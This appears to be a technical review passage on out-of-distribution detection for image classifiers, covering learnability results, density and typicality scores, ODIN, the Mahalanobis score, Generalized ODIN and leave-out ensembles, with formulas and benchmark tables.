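Fang and colleagues prove that disjoint supports are not enough to make detection learnable for many common classes of detector, including neural networks of a fixed size when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri extend the result to learners that can choose any detector. They also show that disjoint supports are not enough even for *non-uniform* learnability, a weaker requirement than *uniform* learnability. Uniform learnability requires a number of samples fixed in advance to be enough for every pair in the domain space. Non-uniform learnability lets the learner decide when it has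 seen enough samples, and the number it needs may depend on the ID distribution, with no limit known beforehand.

The proof uses two situations that the learner can't tell apart. In one, ID values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the other, the ID values have a tiny gap, and every outlier is the same value inside it. However many samples the learner takes before stopping, the gap can be too narrow for them to reveal.

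Suppose the learner ends up accepting any given value with probability $p$. In the situation with the gap, it misses the outliers with probability $p$, which contributes $\alpha p$ to its expected risk. In the other, it flags a share $1-p$ of the ID values, which contributes $(1-\alpha)(1-p)$. Lowering $p$ reduces the first risk and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 1-\alpha$. Both are then $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, so no learner can guarantee a lower expected risk. For $\alpha = 0.1$ the limit is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.1 guaranteed by accepting everything.

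This example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They suggested that detection is learnable if a single detector can do well on both ID and OOD data and the class of detectors is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. The example meets both conditions because each detector it needs accepts the whole interval except one point.

Because there are only finitely many digital images, these results don't always rule out learning to detect OOD images. For fully connected networks, and for detectors that apply the MSP or the energy score to such networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under disjoint supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, provided the network is large enough. However, a theorem by Garov and Chaudhuri implies that if any division of the possible inputs into ID and OOD is allowed, a learner with at most a third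 as many samples as there are possible inputs can't guarantee an expected risk below the smaller of $\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha)/2$. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR-sized images, so every real training set is far too small. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner then can't guarantee a lower expected risk than it would get by accepting every input.

These results cover the worst case, in which an adversary picks the pair of distributions that is hardest for the chosen algorithm. Most systems do not encounter outliers that are all copies of one missing picture. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that an average-case analysis might be more favourable, and they acknowledge that existing theory, including their own, does not explain why detectors succeed on such varied benchmarks. The results still show that a guarantee requires a stronger assumption than "OOD inputs differ from ID inputs".

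### What a gap or a smooth density adds

Garov and Chaudhuri describe a learner that turns any set of assumptions into a detector, the *Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure*. Given a domain space $\mathcal{D}$ and a set of ID samples $S$, it accepts the region

$$\mathcal{B}(S) = \bigcap_{D \in \mathcal{D},\; S \subseteq \text{supp}(D_{\text{in}})} \text{supp}(D_{\text{out}})^c$$

The learner keeps every pair of distributions that could have produced the samples. It then accepts an input only if none of those pairs could produce it as an outlier. As long as the true pair is in the domain space, the miss rate is zero and all errors are false alarms. If disjoint supports are the only assumption, any unseen input might be an outlier, so the learner accepts exact copies of the training inputs and flags everything else.

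If every outlier is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input, the learner can safely accept everything within $\tau$ of an ID sample. For example, if the samples are 1.0, 1.4, 2.1 and 4.0 and $\tau$ is 0.5, it accepts values from 0.5 to 2.6 and from 3.5 to 4.5. An ID value of 3.0 causes a false alarm until the learner sees a sample within 0.5 of it. If the true gap is smaller than 0.5, the learner may accept an outlier at 2.5, and it cannot detect this mistake from ID samples alone.

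The table lists what Garov and Chaudhuri prove under several assumptions:

| Assumption | The claim about images or text | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No input could come from both sources | No |
| Minimum gap of known size | Every outlier differs from every possible ID input by more than a known amount | Yes, and uniformly if the ID data have a known maximum spread |
| Disjoint supports and a smooth ID or OOD density | ID inputs become gradually rarer towards the outliers, or outliers become gradually rarer towards the ID inputs | Yes, and uniformly if the ID data have a known maximum spread |
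| Disjoint supports and a convex ID support | Any blend of two ID inputs is also an ID input | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, with a continuous ID distribution | In addition, ID inputs don't pile up on single points or thin surfaces | Yes, but not uniformly |

The maximum spread limits how much two ID inputs can differ. Without it, the ID data could lie in any number of distant clusters, and no fixed number of samples would be sure to reach most of them. Images satisfy this limit automatically because pixel values have a fixed range. Convexity is much less plausible for raw images, since the average of two dog photographs is a double exposure rather than an ordinary photograph of a dog.

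Whether a minimum gap is plausible depends on how one measures distance. Shifting a photograph of a fence by a few pixels changes most of the pixel values but not what the picture shows. For the bank's chatbot, "How do I freeze my card?" is an ID question and "How do I freeze my cake?" is not, though they differ by one word. Distances between a trained network's features may match differences in meaning better, and Garov and Chaudhuri consider a gap plausible there. But a gap between cats and airplanes can disappear in the features of a network that learned only to tell cats from dogs.

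Even with a gap, the guarantee needs a lot of data in high dimensions. The proof divides the space into small cells and requires a sample in every cell that holds a significant share of the ID data. In $n$ dimensions, with maximum spread $R$ and gap $\tau$, there can be up to $(2\sqrt{n}R/\tau)^n$ cells. If the spread is ten times the gap, there are at most 800 cells in two dimensions, and about 155,000 samples are enough to keep the risk below 5% with 95% probability. In ten dimensions, the bound is about $10^{18}$ cells. Real data probably need fewer samples because they occupy only a small part of the space, but the theorem doesn't give a number.

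A smooth density can replace the minimum gap. The condition, called Hölder continuity, limits how quickly the density $f$ can change:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le C\,|x-x'|^{\gamma}$$

The learner has to know the constants $C$ and $\gamma$ in advance. Suppose the ID density is smooth, with $C = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The ID density is zero wherever outliers can occur, so it can't exceed 0.1 within 0.05 of those places. A learner can therefore estimate the ID density and accept only the regions where it is high enough. If the OOD density is smooth instead, few outliers can lie very close to ID inputs, and the learner can accept a small neighbourhood around each sample. These two cases give some theoretical support to density-based and distance-based detectors, although a learner can't tell from ID data whether the OOD density is smooth.

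Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under other sets of assumptions. One set requires that an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs cover the whole input space, with upper and lower limits on its density, that a perfect detector exist, and that the class of detectors be simple enough. If the ID and OOD supports are also disjoint, outliers are spread over everything the ID data leave empty. The earlier counterexample no longer works because outliers can't be confined to one tiny gap. For images, though, the empty part is almost entirely noise unless the builder first restricts the space to something like natural photographs.

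### Do outliers have low density?

Many detectors rely on the simpler idea that outliers fall where ID data are rare. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) provide some evidence for this in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*. They modelled the features inside a classifier and found that its errors tended to occur when those features had low probability. They used this finding to detect ordinary test mistakes, deliberately manipulated inputs and OOD inputs.

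The assumption is easy to test when the ID distribution is N(0,1) and the score is its density,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2}$$

A value closer to zero gets a higher score, so the AUROC is the probability that a random ID value is closer to zero than a random outlier. If the outliers have mean 4 and standard deviation 1, the AUROC is about 0.995. A threshold that accepts the 95% of ID values between −1.96 and 1.96 accepts only 2% of the outliers.

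If the outliers have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the AUROC is about 0.06, far worse than guessing. These outliers cluster around the point of highest density, so the same threshold accepts almost all of them. The density is exact in both cases, so better estimation or more ID data would not help. Reversing the score would raise the second AUROC to about 0.94 but reduce the first to 0.005.

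This failure is more serious in high dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, recall that a standard normal distribution in $D$ dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but its samples mostly lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{D}$ from there. With 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR image, that distance is about 55, and samples almost never come near the centre.

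One response is to flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. The *typical set* contains the inputs whose log density is close to the average for ID data. For N(0,1), the average of $x^2$ is 1, so a typicality score prefers values for which $x^2$ is close to 1. The two scores have these AUROCs:

| Outliers | Density | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 4, standard deviation 1 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
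| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 6.3% | 77.8% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.1 | 68.0% | 7.9% |

Typicality does much better on outliers near the centre and much worse on outliers near 1, where it gives its highest scores. The ID data don't determine which of these outliers will occur. Le Lan and Dinh also point out that infinitely many regions contain exactly 95% of N(0,1). Such a region can leave out both tails, only the values below −1.64, or a narrow band between about −0.06 and 0.06, and the three resulting detectors have the same false-alarm rate.

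### House numbers and the CIFAR-10 model

The failure also occurs with real images. Deep generative models learn to produce images like those in their training set, and some types can also compute an image's likelihood, meaning its probability or density under the model. Models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST did the same with MNIST digits. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath recount that using likelihood as the score for these pairs was worse than guessing.

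One explanation is that the house numbers resemble the outliers near the centre of the normal distribution. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input lies in the model's typical set. The method worked in many of the difficult cases, but its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically with the type of generative model. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) also start from the difference between typical and high-density regions and argue that the failure of likelihood tests doesn't necessarily mean the model is badly calibrated.

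Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think the models estimate the density of house numbers incorrectly. The typical-set explanation requires house numbers to be possible, if very rare, samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution, and they find it implausible that one would ever appear, however many images were drawn. If house numbers are impossible there, a perfect model would give them zero density and every CIFAR-10 image a positive density, so the AUROC would be 100%. They also show that a model can produce good images and assign high likelihoods to new ID images while still failing at OOD detection. On their view, methods inspired by typicality may work because they happen to correct the model's errors.

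This account is convincing for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose images have so little in common, but less so for near-OOD data, where ID and OOD inputs may overlap and even a perfect density estimate can rank them badly.

Le Lan and Dinh find a problem that remains even when the model is perfect, because a density depends on how one writes the data down. If an invertible function $f$ converts each input to another format, the density changes as follows:

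$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

The last factor corrects for local stretching. The density falls where the conversion spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. The density can therefore rank the same images differently depending on whether they are stored as raw pixel values or in another lossless form, even though both forms contain the same information.

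In the normal example, we can replace each value with the share of the distribution below it, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 4 becomes 0.99997. The converted ID data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every point has a density of 1 and the score can't distinguish any outlier from ID data. Typicality also fails, since every point now has the average log density. With other conversions, Le Lan and Dinh can give the points almost any ranking.

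Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, a sound method should give the same answer in every invertible representation, because whether an object is an outlier shouldn't depend on its file format. According to appliedAI TransferLab, ICLR 2020 rejected their paper mainly because the reviewers didn't accept this principle. One can reasonably hold that some representations are better than others and that a builder should choose a good one, but that choice expresses knowledge about outliers that didn't come from the density. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making such prior knowledge explicit.

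The two critiques conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the ID density is positive everywhere. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider a perfect model that gives outliers a density of exactly zero, which remains zero after an ordinary change of representation. A trained model usually gives every image some positive density, so its ranking of outliers depends on both its errors and how the data are represented.

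### The outliers behind a score

If the builder knew $D_{\text{out}}$, the best score would be the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Bitterwolf and colleagues' result about uniform noise is the case where the OOD density is constant. The ratio also helps explain the problem of representation. Outliers spread evenly in one format are spread unevenly in another, so changing the format changes which outliers the density score is best for. If the conversion spreads the ID data evenly between 0 and 1, outliers spread evenly in the new format have the same distribution as the ID data, and the score is useless for detecting them.

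A detector built without OOD data therefore still depends on an assumption about outliers. The assumption may concern their distance from the ID data, how smoothly their density falls, or the representation in which they look rare. It is often hard to notice because it is built into a formula or a choice of features.

A builder who simulates outliers expresses such a belief through examples. Holding out training classes assumes that future outliers will resemble classes the builder already has, while virtual outliers are usually placed just outside the ID data in a network's feature space. The builder can often inspect these examples and judge whether real outliers are likely to resemble them, but the belief may still be wrong. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained on outliers made by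 perturbing the training images fail on certain OOD datasets. Their alternative uses no outliers and computes a likelihood ratio from a single generative model, but a likelihood ratio also detects some kinds of outlier better than others.

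## Detectors built and tuned on in-distribution data alone

A builder with no outliers can train a classifier on ID data, compute a score from it, and use more ID data to choose the score's parameters. Two influential early scores, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, almost fit this description. Neither retrains the classifier, but researchers got their best-known results by tuning the parameters separately on samples from each OOD test set.

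### ODIN

ODIN modifies the MSP in two ways. It first divides the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}, \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_i S_i(x;T)$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax. ODIN usually sets $T$ to 1000, which makes the class probabilities almost equal but can change which inputs get the higher maximum probability. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets the logits 5 for dog, 3 for cat and −6 for truck, while an unfamiliar image gets 5, 2 and 1. The dog should score higher, but its MSP is 0.88 and the unfamiliar image's is 0.94. At $T = 1000$ the dog does score higher, with 0.3348 compared to 0.3341.

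The MSP depends mostly on the gap between the two highest logits. At a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and all the others. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN, found that this average gap tends to be larger for ID images. A dog, for example, may look somewhat like a cat but nothing like a truck, so the average gap can be large even when the gap between the top two logits is small.

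ODIN also changes the input slightly before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S_{\text{ODIN}}(x)\bigr)$$

Every pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability. For small $\varepsilon$, the log of the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. This sum tends to be larger for ID images, so an ID image usually ends up with a higher score than an OOD image that started with the same score. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the temperature generally contributes more to the separation than the perturbation does.

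To choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$, the ODIN paper held out 1,000 images from each OOD test set. It tried ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes between 0 and 0.004, kept the pair with the lowest FPR95, and tested on the remaining images from the same set. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the best temperature was 1000 for every test set. The best $\varepsilon$ was 0.0014 for most of them and 0 for patches cut from LSUN, a dataset of scene images. On patches cut from Tiny ImageNet photographs, ODIN had an FPR95 of 4.3%, compared with 34.7% for MSP.

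The paper argues that the choice of tuning set hardly matters, and its cross-checks mostly support this. With the same network, six of the seven tuning sets each gave an FPR95 of 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR size. Tuning on the LSUN patches raised it to 14.9%, still far below the MSP's 40.7%. However, five of the seven sets were versions of just three photograph collections, the other two were noise, and results with images of house numbers are less reassuring.

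### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. Let $z$ be the feature vector that the network computes for an input. The method calculates the mean $\mu_c$ of these vectors for each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that describes how features vary around their class mean. The score is

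$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction rescaled by how much the ID data vary along it. For example, suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis scores are −1 and −16, because a deviation of 2 is common in the first feature and very rare in the second.

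Lee and colleagues justify the formula by noting that if each class has normally distributed features with a common covariance, the class probabilities take the softmax form. But a network can have a softmax output without normally distributed features, so the formula rests on an assumption about the ID data as well as one about where outliers fall.

Everything in the formula comes from ID data, but the full method adds an input perturbation like ODIN's, chosen to raise the Mahalanobis score, and a weighted sum of scores from several layers of the network, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell S_\ell(x)$. Both need tuning. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD set under test to choose the perturbation size, and set the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by training a logistic regression to separate the same two groups of images.

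These additions made a large difference. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN house numbers as the OOD data, a ResNet (another common type of network) had these AUROCs:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% |
| ODIN, tuned on SVHN | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only, no perturbation | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.1% |

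The version with nothing to tune beat the MSP but not the tuned ODIN.

Because OOD images may be unavailable, Lee and colleagues also tuned both detectors on adversarial images, which are ID images altered slightly to make the classifier err. The Mahalanobis score lost little on most pairs of datasets. Its largest losses came with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. With a ResNet, its AUROC fell from about 98% to 84.4% on SVHN, 87.9% on Tiny ImageNet and 82.3% on LSUN. With a DenseNet, it fell from 97.2% to 91.8% on SVHN and hardly changed on the other two. Tuning on adversarial images also lowered ODIN's AUROC with the ResNet from 93.9% to 72.0% on SVHN, below the 79.5% of the MSP, the score ODIN was meant to improve.

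Mahalanobis++, the strong far-OOD method in the 2026 comparison by Shen and colleagues, is a later version of this score.

### Generalized ODIN

Hsu and colleagues set out to remove the OOD data from ODIN's tuning. They start from the rule for conditional probability. If $d_{\text{in}}$ means "this input comes from the training distribution", then

$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

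An ordinary classifier outputs only the quotient, which is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 for the strange input in the example. A familiar input with 0.88/0.98 also gives about 0.9. The two inputs differ in both numerator and denominator, so a network that computed these separately would be a detector as well as a classifier.

Their network imitates this division. Each logit is the quotient of two functions of the feature vector $z$:

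$$f_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}$$

The function $h_i$ measures how well the input matches class $i$, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that all classes share. Training applies the softmax and the usual classification loss to the quotients $h_i(x)/g(x)$, so it needs only labelled ID data. At test time, the score is either $g(x)$ or the largest $h_i(x)$.

Hsu and colleagues tried three versions of $h_i$, each comparing $z$ with a learned vector $w_i$ for the class. DeConf-I uses the inner product (plus a constant), DeConf-E uses minus the squared distance, and DeConf-C uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

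$$h_i(x) = \frac{w_i^\top z}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert}$$

Suppose a clear photograph has cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 with three classes, and $g$ is 0.1. Dividing the cosines by $g$ gives logits of 8, 3 and 1, and the top class gets a probability of 99%. An odd image has cosines of 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05, and $g$ is 0.05. Its logits are also 8, 3 and 1, so its top class gets the same probability. The detector uses the largest cosine as its score, which is 0.8 for the photograph and 0.4 for the odd image. The lower score reflects the odd image's weaker match to its class.

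The hope is that training produces this pattern. It is hard to make $h_i$ large for an unusual training image, but the network can reduce its loss by making $g$ small instead. A typical image already has a large $h_i$, so there is less pressure to make $g$ small. If the same behaviour extends to OOD inputs, both $h_i$ and $g$ will be low for them.

The training loss does not require this, because it depends only on the quotient, which stays the same if both $h_i$ and $g$ are halved. The analogy with probabilities is also loose, because the network divides before applying the softmax, whereas the rule for conditional probability divides the probabilities themselves. Hsu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to learn the two parts without OOD examples, and that the structure encourages the decomposition but does not guarantee it.

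Their experiments suggest that the decomposition often fails even when detection works. If $g$ behaved like $p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)$, it would be a good score on its own, and it mostly was with ResNet classifiers for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With CIFAR-100, however, the $g$ of DeConf-C had AUROCs between 36% and 54% on six sets of real images, no better than guessing, while $h_i$ had AUROCs between 92% and 94%. Heavy dropout, which randomly switches off features during training to reduce overfitting, raised the AUROCs of $g$ to between 75% and 90% on these sets but lowered those of $h_i$.

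The divisor may help for a simpler reason in DeConf-C. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without a divisor a classifier with 100 classes can never give its top class a probability above about 7%. It can't fit the training labels properly, and its AUROCs on the same six sets were only 60% to 65%. Much of the improvement from adding $g$ could come from allowing larger logits. Squared distances have no such limit, so this doesn't explain DeConf-E, where the divisor raised the AUROCs from 71–78% to 90–96%. Dividing the logits evidently helps, but probably not for the reason the probability formula suggests.

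### Choosing the perturbation without outliers

Generalized ODIN keeps ODIN's input perturbation but chooses its size differently. Hsu and colleagues try six values and select the one that gives held-out ID images the highest total score:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in \text{ID validation}} S(\tilde{x})$$

The rule relies on ODIN's observation that perturbations raise ID scores more than OOD scores, so a size that raises ID scores a lot should also widen the gap between them. But the rule doesn't measure this gap, so it can select a size that narrows it. Suppose that before perturbation the average score is 0.80 for ID images and 0.60 for OOD images. A small perturbation changes these averages to 0.85 and 0.61, and a larger one changes them to 0.90 and 0.88. The rule selects the larger perturbation, although it shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.02.

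In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the rule improved detection for several scores. Hsu and colleagues also applied it to ODIN, with $T$ fixed at 1000, and to the Mahalanobis score, with equal weights for all layers. The modified ODIN did not always improve on the MSP. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC against SVHN was 63.9%, compared with 87.7% for the MSP. Either the fixed temperature or the perturbation could explain the lower AUROC.

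### The price of giving up OOD tuning

The most informative comparison uses DenseNet networks, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data. "Tuned" means that the detector's parameters were set using a sample of SVHN images.

| Detector | AUROC, tuned | AUROC, no OOD data | FPR95, tuned | FPR95, no OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | nothing to tune | 78.1% | nothing to tune | 81.1% |
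| ODIN | 93.8% | 85.6% | 29.4% | 64.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.2% | 89.9% | 17.5% | 56.7% |
| DeConf-C | not tested | 95.9% | not tested | 23.0% |

Without OOD data to tune on, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score lose seven or eight points of AUROC, and the share of house-number images they accept as in-distribution more than doubles or triples. DeConf-C, which uses no house-number images for training or tuning, beats the tuned ODIN and comes close to the tuned Mahalanobis score.

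The differences don't isolate the effect of tuning, because Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from Lee and colleagues, who had trained their own networks. The MSP, which has no parameters to tune, had an AUROC of 82.7% in one paper and 78.1% in the other, so part of the gap comes from the networks. The same problem appears on other OOD sets, where it can favor the untuned detector. On shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, ODIN had an AUROC of 85.2% with tuning and 91.1% without it, and removing useful information can't explain an improvement of that size.

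DeConf-C's advantage also depends on the network. With a ResNet, its AUROC against SVHN was 93.2%, compared with 98.4% for the Mahalanobis score tuned by Lee and colleagues. It requires training a new classifier, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by between one and three percentage points.

### New classes in a familiar style

CIFAR-100 photographs and house numbers differ in both content and appearance, so a detector can succeed by noticing either. Hsu and colleagues separated the two using DomainNet, a collection of 345 classes in several visual styles. They trained a ResNet on photographs of 173 classes and tested it on photographs of the other classes, and on sketches and quick line drawings of both groups. None of the detectors used OOD data for tuning. The table gives their AUROCs:

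| OOD data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| Sketches, training classes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| Sketches, new classes | 81.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 89.1% |
| Line drawings, training classes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% |
| Line drawings, new classes | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 97.4% |

New classes in the familiar style were the hardest case for every detector, and the only case in the table where the plain MSP performed best. At the usual threshold, DeConf-C accepted 86% of these photographs and the MSP accepted 85%, so neither would be much use.

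DeConf-C is much better at detecting familiar classes drawn in an unfamiliar style than unfamiliar classes in a familiar style. This helps if the classifier fails on drawings. But if the classifier can still recognise a drawn dog, the detector raises false alarms on drawings that would have been classified correctly, while accepting most images of unfamiliar classes, which the classifier can't label correctly.

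ODIN has a similar weakness even with tuning. In an experiment from the original paper, a DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes had to detect images from the other 20. Tuning ODIN on images of those 20 classes reduced the FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. The tuned score still barely separates the two groups of classes, so the lack of OOD data for tuning probably isn't the main obstacle in this case.

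The Mahalanobis score did worst on DomainNet, where it was close to chance on new photographs. This may be partly because every layer had the same weight. If the features are roughly normal, the typical squared distance from the class mean equals the number of features, so a layer with 300 features contributes about three times as much to the sum as a layer with 100. Equal weights therefore favour wide layers, whether or not those layers detect outliers well.

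### Detectors that use no samples

Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, went further and asked what a user can do with only the trained network. The user can inspect the network's weights but has no OOD data and no ID data for tuning. The training data may be private, too large to distribute, or lost.

A trained network still holds some information about its training set. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using means and standard deviations estimated during training. After rescaling, the values for ID inputs should average about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, so a large departure suggests an outlier. A well-trained classifier also tends to produce feature vectors that are long and closely aligned with the last layer's weight vector for the correct class, so a short or badly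 aligned vector also suggests an outlier.

No indicator worked best everywhere, so Begon and Geurts added most of them together. The indicators have very different ranges, and without ID data they couldn't standardise them in the normal way. They fed the network uniform random noise instead, and used the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each indicator $u_i$ on this noise:

$$H(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

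A high $H$ means the input is less like the training data, so $-H$ is a score in the usual sense. The noise only puts the indicators on comparable scales and doesn't train the detector to recognize outliers.

The table below gives AUROCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The last column is for a linear classifier that took the indicators as inputs and was trained on the same kind of OOD data as in the test.

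| OOD data | MSP | Sum of indicators | Trained on ID and OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (Gaussian) | 89.3% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 91.9% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 87.1% | 88.9% | 90.8% |
| LSUN | 90.1% | 91.6% | 96.1% |

The sum clearly improves detection of noise and house numbers, whose low-level statistics differ from those of CIFAR-10. It improves detection of Tiny ImageNet only slightly, but so does training on real outliers. Most of the remaining errors on Tiny ImageNet come from the indicators, which don't separate it well from CIFAR-10 in any simple combination. Begon and Geurts also found that unseen classes that closely resemble the training data remain difficult to detect.

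Without any samples, setting a threshold is harder than ranking inputs. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, a threshold of about −122 on $H$ would flag a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and accept a quarter of Tiny ImageNet images. A user with no ID data cannot know that −122 is a sensible value, and the range of $H$ varies between networks. Begon and Geurts recommend collecting a few inputs after deployment and labelling them if possible. In their view, a fully automatic threshold requires an assumption about the OOD data, such as the share of inputs that will be OOD.

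### What in-distribution data can and cannot tune

ID data is enough for the parts of building a detector that depend only on the ID distribution. Even a modest set can be used to choose a threshold that gives a target false alarm rate. ID data can also determine the class means and covariance in the Mahalanobis score, and show whether a change to the network reduces its accuracy.

Layer weights, the perturbation size and the choice between two scores matter because they affect how well a detector separates ID from OOD inputs, and ID data include no OOD inputs to compare against. If the logistic regression that Lee and colleagues used for the layer weights were trained only on ID examples, it could fit them perfectly by classifying every input as ID. Maximising the ID score has the same flaw, since a detector that gives every input the highest possible score would do best. The rule used by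 Hsu and colleagues avoids this extreme only because the score is already fixed and the perturbation has to be small.

A builder can avoid tuning by using default values, but these often come from earlier experiments with outliers. Hsu and colleagues set $T$ to 1000 because the ODIN paper had found that high temperatures work well on its OOD sets. Begon and Geurts took a default $\varepsilon$ of 0.0008 from the same line of work for their comparison with ODIN, and they left some indicators out of their sum after these had failed on Gaussian noise. DeConf-C became the featured version of Generalized ODIN because it was the most robust of its three versions across OOD test sets. Results on outliers thus helped to decide which settings and designs to use, even though none of these detectors was trained on outliers. Their published performance may therefore be somewhat better than a builder should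 expect from a new design never tested on OOD data.

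## Simulating OOD data by holding out training classes

Classes from a labelled training set can stand in for outliers if the network doesn't train on them. For example, a builder can train a network on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving out cats and trucks, and then use images of cats and trucks wherever real outliers would otherwise be needed. Results for one pair of classes may be unrepresentative, so the builder repeats the process with some of the other 44 possible pairs.

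### Training on the held-out classes

Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, divided the training classes at random into five groups and trained five networks, each with a different group as its outliers. On CIFAR-10, each network learned to classify eight classes and used the other two as outliers. Training minimised

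$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \beta \max\bigl(m + \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[H(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{held out}}[H(x)],\; 0\bigr)$$

Here $H(x) = -\sum_i p(i \mid x)\log p(i \mid x)$ is the entropy of the class probabilities. It is 0 when one class gets all the probability and log 8 ≈ 2.08 when eight classes share it equally. The second term is a penalty that is zero once the average entropy of the held-out images exceeds that of the known images by the margin $m$, which Vyas and colleagues set to 0.4. If the averages are 0.3 for known images and 0.5 for held-out ones, the penalty is 0.2 times the weight $\beta$. If the held-out average is 0.7 instead, the penalty is zero and training stops pushing the averages apart.

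The margin matters because a network can overfit to the held-out classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and iSUN, a set of scene photographs, as the OOD data, the method had an AUROC of 95.7%. Widening the entropy difference without limit reduced this to 88.3%. Giving the held-out images an extra "unknown" label reduced it to 69.0% and lowered classification accuracy from 80% to 54%.

At test time, each of the five networks computes its top probability minus its entropy, using ODIN's temperature of 1000 and a small perturbation of the input. The detector averages these five values to get the score. Dogs are a held-out class for only one of the networks, while an outlier belongs to none of the classes that any network was trained to recognize, so a dog should score higher. The deployed system has to run all five networks on every input.

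The table gives the FPR95 for a Wide ResNet with CIFAR-100 as the ID data:

| OOD data | ODIN | Leave-out ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 55.9% | 24.5% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 56.5% | 16.5% |
| Uniform noise | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 1.0% | 98.3% |

ODIN's published figures come from tuning on samples of each test set, which makes the ensemble's lead on photographs more impressive and its deficit on noise somewhat more excusable. But accepting nearly every noise image is a serious fault in a detector, regardless of how ODIN was tuned. The ensemble's AUROC against uniform noise was still 83.4%, so the noise scored below most CIFAR-100 images, but almost all of it scored above the acceptance threshold.

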